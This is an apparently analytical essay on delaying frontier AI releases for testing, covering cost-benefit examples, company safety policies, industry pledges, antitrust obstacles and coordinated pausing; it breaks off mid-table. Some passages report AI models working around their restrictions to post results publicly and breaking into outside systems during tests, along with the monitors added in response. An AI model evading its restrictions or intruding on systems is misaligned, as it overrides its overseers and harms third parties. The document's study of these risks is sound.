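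The conclusion also depends on two things the commenter left out, how likely the developer is to get there first and whether stopping would persuade anyone else to slow down. If the developer has a one in three chance of getting there first, the chance that things go well is 67% if it continues and 60% if it stops. Suppose that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping alone would then be the better choice if it had more than a 19% chance of bringing that slowdown about. For a developer certain to get there first, that chance would have to exceed 57%.

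These percentages are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Häggström expects that a dramatic stop would raise awareness, while Anthropic expects that rivals would carry on. The argument also relies on the developer's belief that it is safer than its competitors, and every developer has a motive to believe this.

Delaying a release briefly is a much smaller step than stopping. A company that waits another month for testers to finish keeps competing and can launch its next model on time. The risk of losing its lead to a rival is therefore a weak reason to refuse a few more weeks of testing, unless the lead is only a few weeks long.

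### Were the delays publicity?

Some people suspect that developers announce delays to impress the public. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed other cynical explanations for the pauses that August. Developers might want rules that keep out newcomers, need to control spending before selling shares, or lack computing power. He also took seriously the possibility that they were frightened by what they had built.

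Anthropic's training delay is open to the same doubt. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. If so, the delay would not have slowed the company down. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the original schedule. A third commenter replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

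The suspicion is less convincing when a developer visibly gives something up. The computer scientist Bau (2026) recalled that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 had felt to him like theatre, because the company had nothing to lose. He contrasted this with Mythos. By 2026 Anthropic had paying customers who wanted its best model, and it refused to sell Mythos to most of them for nine weeks after announcing it. Anthropic may also have gained publicity, but a company that only wanted attention could have got it with a shorter hold.

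Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the pauses were a good first step, but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. An outside evaluator could check for such controls by comparing a developer's safeguards at the start and end of a hold, which would be more informative than trying to work out the company's motives. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company who might be able to make that comparison.

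## When does a longer wait before release do harm?

Even a developer that is able to hold a model back may be wrong to do so. Users find faults that testers miss, and a long wait keeps the public from benefiting from the model or getting used to it. The developer may also keep using the model internally, in which case the delay does not reduce some of the most serious risks.

### Learning from use

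OpenAI calls its practice of releasing each model and learning from the results "iterative deployment". In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, the company says it now expects a series of steadily more useful models. It therefore argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next model safe is to learn from the current one. If AI were instead going to leap suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, OpenAI thinks developers could only practise for that moment, by treating weak models with "outsized caution".

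In a post on safety and alignment, OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of the older, more cautious approach. The first version of the post, quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called that caution "disproportionate". But OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, which was itself a kind of iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who helped write OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and later headed its policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the post inclined OpenAI to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

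His second objection matters more for the length of a buffer. Learning from mistakes is a good policy when the mistakes are small and correctable, as with a chatbot that insults people, but not when a model might help someone make a biological weapon, because the first mistake could kill thousands of people. OpenAI partly accepts this, and says it may limit access to trusted users, confine a model to a constrained environment, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself if the model's risks become unacceptable.

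OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions so that it could post its results on a public website. Earlier models had given up on the same task.

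OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. Engineers then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access only after this check.

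OpenAI learned all of this without giving the public access, though it presents it as support for iterative deployment. A developer can therefore get much of the learning from a staged release with far less exposure, but it eventually has to include people outside its own staff.

### Small steps and large ones

OpenAI has argued that a gradual transition to powerful AI gives people and institutions time to understand it, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. A developer that kept its models private for years and then released a far stronger one would not give them that time.

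However, a delay makes the steps between public models larger only if the developer skips releases. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every two months. If it holds each one for three months, the public still gets a new model every two months, and each improvement is the same size. If it released only every fourth model, the public would face eight months of progress at once.

Developers can also help people prepare by describing a model before they release it. In January 2025, METR gave the example of image generators. People who know that a model can produce extremely realistic photographs can be suspicious of images, even if they have never used the model. But a description is a poor substitute for access, because many people will ignore a tool they can't try.

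### Defenders before attackers

If a model can find flaws in software, the people who maintain that software need access to it before criminals have the same ability. Suppose attackers will get that ability from another developer's model in month eight. Maintainers would have seven months to make repairs if the first developer gave them access in month one, but only two months if it waited until month six.

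This is a strong objection to keeping a model from everyone, but not to a staged release that gives defenders access first, as with Mythos and Astra. The main difficulty is that defenders work slowly. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had patched only about 1% of the flaws it had found. Small organisations are also unlikely to be among a developer's partners, so they depend on others to check the software they use.

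### What people go without

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. *A Eulogy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Olang', 2026), written as a mock funeral speech, describes losing access to the models in Nairobi. A suspension probably hurts more than a delay, because it takes away something people have begun to use. People waiting for a new model can keep using the old one, so they lose only the difference between the two.

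That difference can still add up. The earlier example of an eight-week delay counted the harm an accident would do to everyone, but left out what users lose by waiting. Suppose the new model would give each of 100 million people an extra $1 of value a week, beyond what they pay for it. They would lose $800 million over the eight weeks, and the developer would miss $160 million in sales. The $200 million the developer would lose from customers leaving doesn't count toward the total loss, because rivals would gain roughly the same amount.

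The delay then costs society $960 million. To justify that, it must reduce the chance of a $50 billion accident by 1.92 percentage points, compared with 0.72 in the earlier calculation. Testing that lowers the chance by three points is still worthwhile. But if each user would gain $2 a week, the delay must lower it by 3.52 points, and the same testing no longer justifies the wait. A buffer can therefore be too long even for someone who counts all the harm an accident would do.

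### Using a model without releasing it

All these arguments rest on the assumption that a model has little effect before release. METR disputed this in its January 2025 paper, arguing that tests before release do little about theft and come too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use.

Incidents in 2026 support METR's argument. During the developers' own tests, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off, and that Anthropic was running Claude without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents. A later release date would not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during testing.

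A developer can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

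If METR is right, a developer could add three months to the public's wait without slowing its research. The public would also find it harder to see how fast AI was improving. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The results for internal models make that reading hard to defend. Rivals would also see less, which makes it harder for companies to hold back together in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

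### How far ahead are the internal models?

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (November 2026) uses a chart from METR's assessment to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. The chart scores models on the AECI, an index based on benchmark results, and dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Averaged over every day from late February to late September 2026, the gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable was unavailable.

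dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, uses a trend of 29 points a year for Anthropic's recent progress. At that rate, 5 points is about two months of progress. The gap may since have grown. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) noted on 4 December that Anthropic had reported an internal model at 186.3, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That is nearly three months of progress, though a gap on one day is not directly comparable with a seven-month average.

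These figures are rough because, as dprkay notes, the error bars on the chart are very large. Benchmarks may also miss the abilities that matter most inside a lab. In August, Anthropic described an internal-only model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It scored just 1.5 points higher on the AECI, but the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that this understates the difference in capability, because Anthropic had little reason to give a research tool a wide range of general skills.

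Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen. Releasing a model takes a lot of work on safeguards, user interfaces and arrangements with cloud providers, and a company racing to build the next model may prefer to put that effort into research. Faster progress also makes the same delay matter more. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast, a two-month lag would amount to about 10 points instead of 5.

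### Should developers use only released models for research?

Brinton proposes that developers use only publicly released models in their own research. Brinton thinks this would reveal more about what AI can do and ease the race between developers, but would not slow progress enough on its own. Patel would go further and require a model to be public for 90 days before its developer uses it to build a successor. He would still let developers take time to add safeguards, and let the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research.

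Both argue that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building other models. This is convincing if the danger is that the model will disobey its developer, since a model with access to research systems could do more damage than one answering customers' questions. It is less convincing if the danger comes from the users. A model that follows instructions perfectly might be safe with a few hundred vetted researchers but not with millions of strangers, some of whom want to make weapons.

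The proposals could also shorten testing. At present, a developer can extend testing while its researchers use the model. Under Brinton's rule, each extra week before release would also delay that use by a week, so a developer in a close race would have a new reason to release early. Patel's rule has the same problem, because his 90 days begin only at release.

A fixed wait before internal use would avoid this, because a developer could not shorten it by releasing sooner. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies. But the public would learn less than under Brinton's rule, because the developer could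 still keep the model private after the wait.

### Which risks a delay reduces

| Risk | Does a later release reduce it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the model for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons | Yes, until a rival offers the same ability | Safeguards, vetting, early access for defenders |
| The model behaves badly in millions of conversations | Yes, if testers or early users find the fault | Staged release, quick repair |
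| Someone steals the weights | No | Better security before training ends |
| Staff misuse the model | No | Limits on access, monitoring |
| The model causes an accident inside the company | No, if staff are using it meanwhile | Testing before internal use, monitoring |
| The developer builds stronger models faster than it can make them safe | No, and a long wait may hide it | Limits on using new models for research |

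The first two risks are serious enough to justify a buffer, and METR itself calls testing before release probably necessary. But a law or company policy that covers only release does not address the other four. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues for safeguards on risky internal uses as well as on public releases.

Outsiders can examine how developers use models internally before a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. If such checks became routine, a developer could delay a release without leaving the public ignorant of what it was doing.

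### When extra time is worth having

Extra time before a release reduces risk only if someone uses it to find or fix something. In the example where users each gain $1 a week, a week's delay costs society $120 million, so it must remove at least 0.24 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. Suppose the first week of testing removes 3 points, and each later week removes half as much as the one before. The fourth week is still worthwhile because it removes 0.375 points, but the fifth removes only 0.19. The developer would stop after two weeks, because in the earlier example it loses $45 million for each week of delay and would bear only $5 billion of the harm.

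Whether a longer wait helps depends on the fault and on what the developer does with the time. Microsoft had more than two months between the first complaints about its chatbot in India and the launch of Bing, but the time did little good because nobody visibly acted on the complaints. Another month would not have stopped ChatGPT from inventing facts, because OpenAI didn't know how to fix that. But a few more days with GPT-5.5 would have let the British testers who broke its safeguards check OpenAI's repair. A developer could make the purpose of a delay clear by publishing at the start which tests it will run, which faults it intends to fix and what results would end the wait.

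## Can developers restore a common buffer by promises and agreements?

If all developers waited equally long before releasing a model, none would lose customers to a rival in the meantime. In the earlier example of an eight-week delay, this cuts the cost to each developer from $360 million to $160 million. Developers have tried to deal with less careful rivals through clauses in their own safety policies and have signed several joint pledges, but none of these sets a minimum wait before release.

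### What company policies say about rivals

In its *Charter* (2018), OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. But OpenAI itself judges the odds and whether the rival is careful enough, and the promise concerns the end of the race to AGI, not individual model releases.

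Later policies deal mostly with rivals that are less careful. A competitor clause lets a developer relax a safeguard if a rival has released a model without one. The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* applies if another developer builds or releases a model with highly dangerous abilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own requirements only if it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened and the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

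OpenAI's leaders have since criticised this kind of reasoning. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

Anthropic began in 2023 with a firmer promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It would stop training more capable models whenever it lacked the safeguards they required, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a broader exception that allowed it to lower its safeguards if any rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

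In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the firm promise. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. TIME reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

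The condition about being ahead works badly in a close race, because each of two developers may believe the other is slightly in front, and then neither has to wait. Anthropic has still held models back since the change, including Mythos, so a weaker promise has not always meant less caution.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its measures would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and that its adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

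Meta's definition of risk depends partly on what its rivals have released. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as a large biological attack. A model no longer meets that description once people can get the same help elsewhere. A rival's careless release could therefore lower the risk rating of Meta's own model, without anyone at Meta having to invoke an exception.

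### How the least careful developer can set the standard

Suppose developers A, B and C usually test a new model for twelve, eight and two weeks. A's and B's policies let them shorten their testing if a rival releases a comparable model after less testing, provided they stay a little more careful than that rival. C releases after two weeks, so A and B each cut their testing to three. The average falls from more than seven weeks to less than three, although A and B have kept their promises and C never made one. If C tests its next model for one week, A and B can go down to two.

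How much damage this does depends on the fault. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from C's model, they gain little when A's model offers the same help, so A's extra weeks of testing protect few people. This is the strongest case for a competitor clause.

Each model can have faults of its own, so a developer that shortens its testing to match a rival adds to the risk of accidents. Suppose developers A, B and C each have a model with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident after full testing and a 4% chance after a short test. If all three test fully, the chance of at least one accident is about 3%. It rises to 5.9% if C runs only the short test, and to 11.5% if A and B do the same. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully should rule out matching C in this way, but OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful.

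Competitor clauses can also spread a mistake. A developer may wrongly believe that a rival has skipped its tests, just as OpenAI may have misjudged Anthropic's plans before launching ChatGPT. If the developer relaxes its own safeguards in response, the rival then has a real lapse to respond to. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first helps prevent this.

### Would an unconditional promise be better?

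A developer that promises to wait whatever happens may break the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic's firm 2023 commitment lasted less than two and a half years. A weaker promise that a company keeps can protect people better than a strict one that it abandons just as its models become dangerous.

An unconditional promise can also put only the careful developers at a disadvantage. If A tests for twelve weeks while C tests for two, C's new model has no competition for ten weeks. Customers who leave A in that time end up using the less tested model.

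A credible threat to respond may even keep rivals careful. In the earlier game with a three-month wait, a developer gained by releasing early only if its rival took nearly eight weeks to follow. If C knows that A can follow within days, it has little to gain by going first. But A needs time to confirm what C has done, and that delay weakens the threat. If A carries out the threat, the public has two poorly tested models instead of one.

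A developer could promise to test for longer if its competitors do the same. Suppose developer A usually tests for three weeks and promises to test for eight if B and C do too. If B and C make matching promises, all three can move to eight weeks without any of them risking a long wait alone. Each still needs a way to tell whether the others are really testing.

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model in research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Anthropic is thus accepting roughly a sixth to a quarter of that wait alone, and offering to accept the rest if its rivals must too. The 14-day rule covers use in research, so it doesn't lengthen the time before public release.

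### Joint pledges and whether companies kept them

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They promised to test models internally and with outsiders before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, and publish reports on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments left each company to decide how long to test and what result would justify holding a model back.

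*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI did best with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The low scores show that the public had no way to tell whether companies had kept many of their promises. They don't prove that companies broke them, because a company can do good work without publishing it, especially in security.

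In November 2023, leading developers also agreed at a British summit that governments should be able to test models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the British government's institute access to do so. The institute later became a regular tester, but Anthropic could still leave the institute out when releasing Mythos 5.1.

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. They also promised to publish their safety policies by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with published policies by March, all of them signatories.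 Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had signed in Seoul but was not among the twelve.

Publishing a policy is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can comply by setting them high, and it can loosen them later under the competitor clauses.

A pledge that applies only to a "release" does little if a company can give millions of people access to a model and call it an experiment. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report, and told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, a label it had also used for Bard two years earlier. The report appeared some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

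### The statement and the accord of 2026

In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

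They asked for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. This probably helped them gather signatures, but it also means that the companies committed to very little by endorsing the request. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

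1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after deployment. These cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, including models breaking into outside systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company acts on them.

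This could help with failures like Microsoft's in India, where users reported a fault but the launch went ahead. A board committee that receives the testers' findings would find it harder to claim ignorance, and OpenAI's board would presumably have heard of ChatGPT before its launch. But the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so a company could set up all four layers and still test a model for only three days.

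Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as an invitation for the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open whether the measures would later become law.

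The US government has come closer to a common buffer with a voluntary arrangement that Trump created by executive order in June. CGTN (2026) reported that developers can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that gives two days is still taking part. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told CGTN that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

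### What OpenAI proposed in November

In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and incident reporting. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman also took employees through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. The Information expected OpenAI to find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

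On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a more specific measure. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score means better predictions. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they understood their models better and had better ways to monitor them. They would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. (By the usual definition, perplexity can't fall below 1, so OpenAI must be using an adjusted scale.)

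Developers can measure a score like this when a model finishes its first stage of training, often months before launch, so they would know early which models an agreement on release covered. But a model also learns in later stages of training, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to hack. Developers would also want their models to look less capable than they are, to stay under a limit, so outsiders would have to choose the test text and run the test.

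Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that competition drives progress and prevents any one company from gaining too much power, but that there should also be limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

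Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of having no limits. That fairly describes its current effect, but publishing the scores was a real concession, because developers can't share a limit unless they can compare their models.

### What an agreement on release would need

An agreement on buffers has to settle which models it covers, how long developers wait, who checks, what happens after a breach, and what to do about developers that never sign. The existing pledges and proposals leave most of this open:

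| Pledge or proposal | Models covered | Minimum wait before release | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Models stronger than the best of mid-2023 | None | The company and outside testers | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Frontier models | None | Mainly the company | None |
| Executive order, June 2026 | The most powerful models | None; government access for up to 30 days | The government | None for staying out |
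| White House Accord, September 2026 | Frontier models | None | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None |
| Anthropic's rule, November 2026 | Its own new frontier models | None; 14 days before use in research | Anthropic, possibly with outside evaluators | None announced |
| OpenAI's proposals, November 2026 | Models past a limit not yet set | None | Developers check one another | None announced |

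An agreement could cover any model that beats its developer's last fully tested model by a set margin. Comparing against the last fully tested model matters because a series of small updates can add up to a large change. The agreement could count a model as released once it has more than, for example, 10,000 outside users, so that developers couldn't avoid the rules by calling a launch an experiment.

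The 20 working days in the European code of practice would be a reasonable starting length for the buffer. The period should begin when testers receive the version that the developer intends to release. Otherwise a developer could submit an early version and change the model on the last day. If testers find a serious fault, the wait should continue until they have checked the repair.

In the earlier example, a developer that launched eight weeks early while its rivals waited would make $160 million in sales that it would otherwise have missed. Suppose it also won lasting customers worth $200 million from those rivals. To deter the early launch, the expected penalty for breaking the agreement would have to exceed $360 million. Everyone can see an early launch, so a deposit slightly above that sum might be enough. Skipped tests are harder to detect. If checkers noticed them only 30% of the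 time, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion for the same gain.

The easiest penalty to impose on a developer that breaks its promise is to free the others from theirs. This deters a developer only if the others are nearly ready to launch, and if they use that freedom, the common buffer is lost for that round.

A developer that hasn't signed can release while the signatories wait, but this matters less the further behind it is. GLM-5.3 took about eight months to come close to Mythos at exploiting software flaws, and a common wait of four weeks would use up only about an eighth of such a lead. An agreement on release among the leading developers could therefore survive without Chinese signatures, though an agreement to slow training for a year could do so less easily. The release agreement would be more fragile if an outsider were only a month behind and published weights that no one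 could recall.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a way to check such promises. Each frontier developer would give a team from an outside group, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals and reported in November that the work had begun.

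Unlike visiting testers, embedded evaluators could see and record when a developer finished a model, when testing began and which planned tests staff dropped. They could also compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions. To reassure the other signatories without revealing the developer's methods or launch plans, they could report only whether it had kept the agreement.

Amodei's precedent is bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but its record is mixed. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023 found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, and that supervisors had not done enough to make it fix its problems quickly. Those supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks, so access alone is unlikely to restrain a developer determined to launch.

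The evaluators' independence is another difficulty. An evaluator who wants to keep working inside a company has a reason to soften criticism of it, as testers already do. Developers could reduce this problem by paying into a shared fund instead of paying their own evaluators, and by giving up the right to dismiss a team during a release. The evaluators would also need permission to announce a breach. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research speed, and a release agreement would be of little use if a developer could also redact evidence that it had skipped a test.

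### Why competition law gets in the way

Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, said that coordinating a slowdown would bring problems under antitrust law, the American name for competition law. US law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Companies compete on when they launch as well as on price. If they agree to launch later, customers get less for a time, as they do when companies agree to limit production.

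A good motive doesn't make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because antitrust law doesn't let companies argue that competition is itself unreasonable. AI developers who claimed that competition makes them test too little would be making a similar argument.

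Regulators have also acted against agreements about the timing or quality of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the scheme.

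A court might treat a common buffer more leniently than those agreements, because they kept safer technology from the public, while a buffer would make products safer. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. This suggests that AI developers could agree on common tests with fairly little legal risk while each chose its own launch date. Agreeing on the dates themselves would be much riskier, and in the United States a customer or competitor who proved harm in court could recover three times the damage.

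Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. American law offers several routes, though they differ in how much they protect:

- Companies can jointly ask the government for a rule. The law generally protects such requests, which is one reason to address a statement to the government, as the employees did in July.
- The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it plans to challenge a proposed agreement. The letter gives some comfort, but doesn't stop private lawsuits.
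- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement and give those who follow it a defence against antitrust claims. It did so for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Whether AI testing would qualify is uncertain.
- Congress could pass an exemption limited to safety testing, or impose the wait itself, in which case the companies would need no agreement.

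Informal approval is weaker than any of these. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it. The president's signature on the September accord therefore probably would not protect the companies if they used their regular meetings to agree on launch dates.

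### Would it be a cartel?

Critics reasonably suspect that the largest developers would use a safety agreement to protect themselves. Mowshowitz notes that some people dismissed the July statement as profit-seeking. A shared waiting period would let each incumbent sell its old model for longer without fear of a better one. If the agreement also required expensive testing, it could keep newcomers out. An outside examination costing $30 million is about 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $65 billion, but 30% for one that earns $100 million.

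A regulator can't tell a safety agreement from a cartel by its members' profits alone, because either could raise them. In Choi and colleagues' example with a 70% first-mover share, two companies earn about 11% more by waiting together because they have fewer accidents, which benefits customers too. But the same companies might also profit from waiting far longer than any test requires.

A safety agreement needs a maximum wait as well as a minimum, so that members can't keep extending the delay. Members have no need to discuss prices, customers or how much computing power to buy. Any developer should be able to join on the same terms. Newcomers with weaker models would fall below the capability threshold and could release freely. An end date would make members justify the agreement again once they knew how many serious faults they had found in the extra weeks.

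### Coordinated pausing as a worked design

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) designed a scheme in which developers wait together only when tests reveal a danger. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related work, and the other developers pause similar work when they hear about the failure. Researchers then study the danger and prepare safeguards, and developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

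The scheme might work like this for release dates. On the tenth day of testing, outside testers find that A's model can break into well-protected company networks, so A stops its launch. B and C learn which test the model failed, but not how A trained it, and hold back their own new models while they run the same test. B's model passes, so B can launch, but C's model fails. A and C add safeguards, and the same testers test both models again before either is released.

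This burdens society less than a fixed wait, because harmless models go out on time. It also costs A less than pausing alone. In the earlier example, each week of delay cost A $45 million if it waited alone and $20 million if B and C waited too, so a four-week pause would cost $180 million or $80 million. Here B is free to launch, so A's cost would fall somewhere between the two.

The scheme has weak points. A developer that doesn't look for dangerous abilities won't find any, so it never has to pause. A developer that is behind might welcome failing a test, because the leader would have to pause too. False alarms could also cause needless pauses. If three developers each test six models a year, and each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, the scheme would produce almost one false alarm a year. With ten developers, it would produce three. A second, independent test before anyone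 else pauses would remove most of them, but rivals could still launch during the few days it took.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers can pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire one auditor to test all their models, or pause because a law requires it. Voluntary pausing creates the least legal risk but does nothing about a developer that ignores the pressure. A signed agreement is firmer but is the most directly exposed to competition law, which Alaga and Schuett single out as an obstacle.

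A shared auditor would solve more of the practical problems. It would use the same tests for everyone, so no developer could avoid a pause by testing badly or stop a rival by exaggerating a danger. It could also keep launch plans confidential. But the companies would still have agreed to obey its decisions, so they might need an exemption, and they could still leave. A law would bind developers that refused to sign, and the others would not need to make an agreement with their rivals.

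## Can government rules give every developer the same buffer?

A law can make every developer wait, including those that would never sign an agreement. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, similarly argues that some AI companies may voluntarily accept outside monitors inside the company, but only legislation can require all of them to.

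### How a penalty changes the game

In the earlier game between two developers, each gets 8 if both wait and 5 if both release early. If only one releases early, it gets 10 and the other gets 3. Suppose the government now imposes a penalty of 3 on any developer that releases early.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
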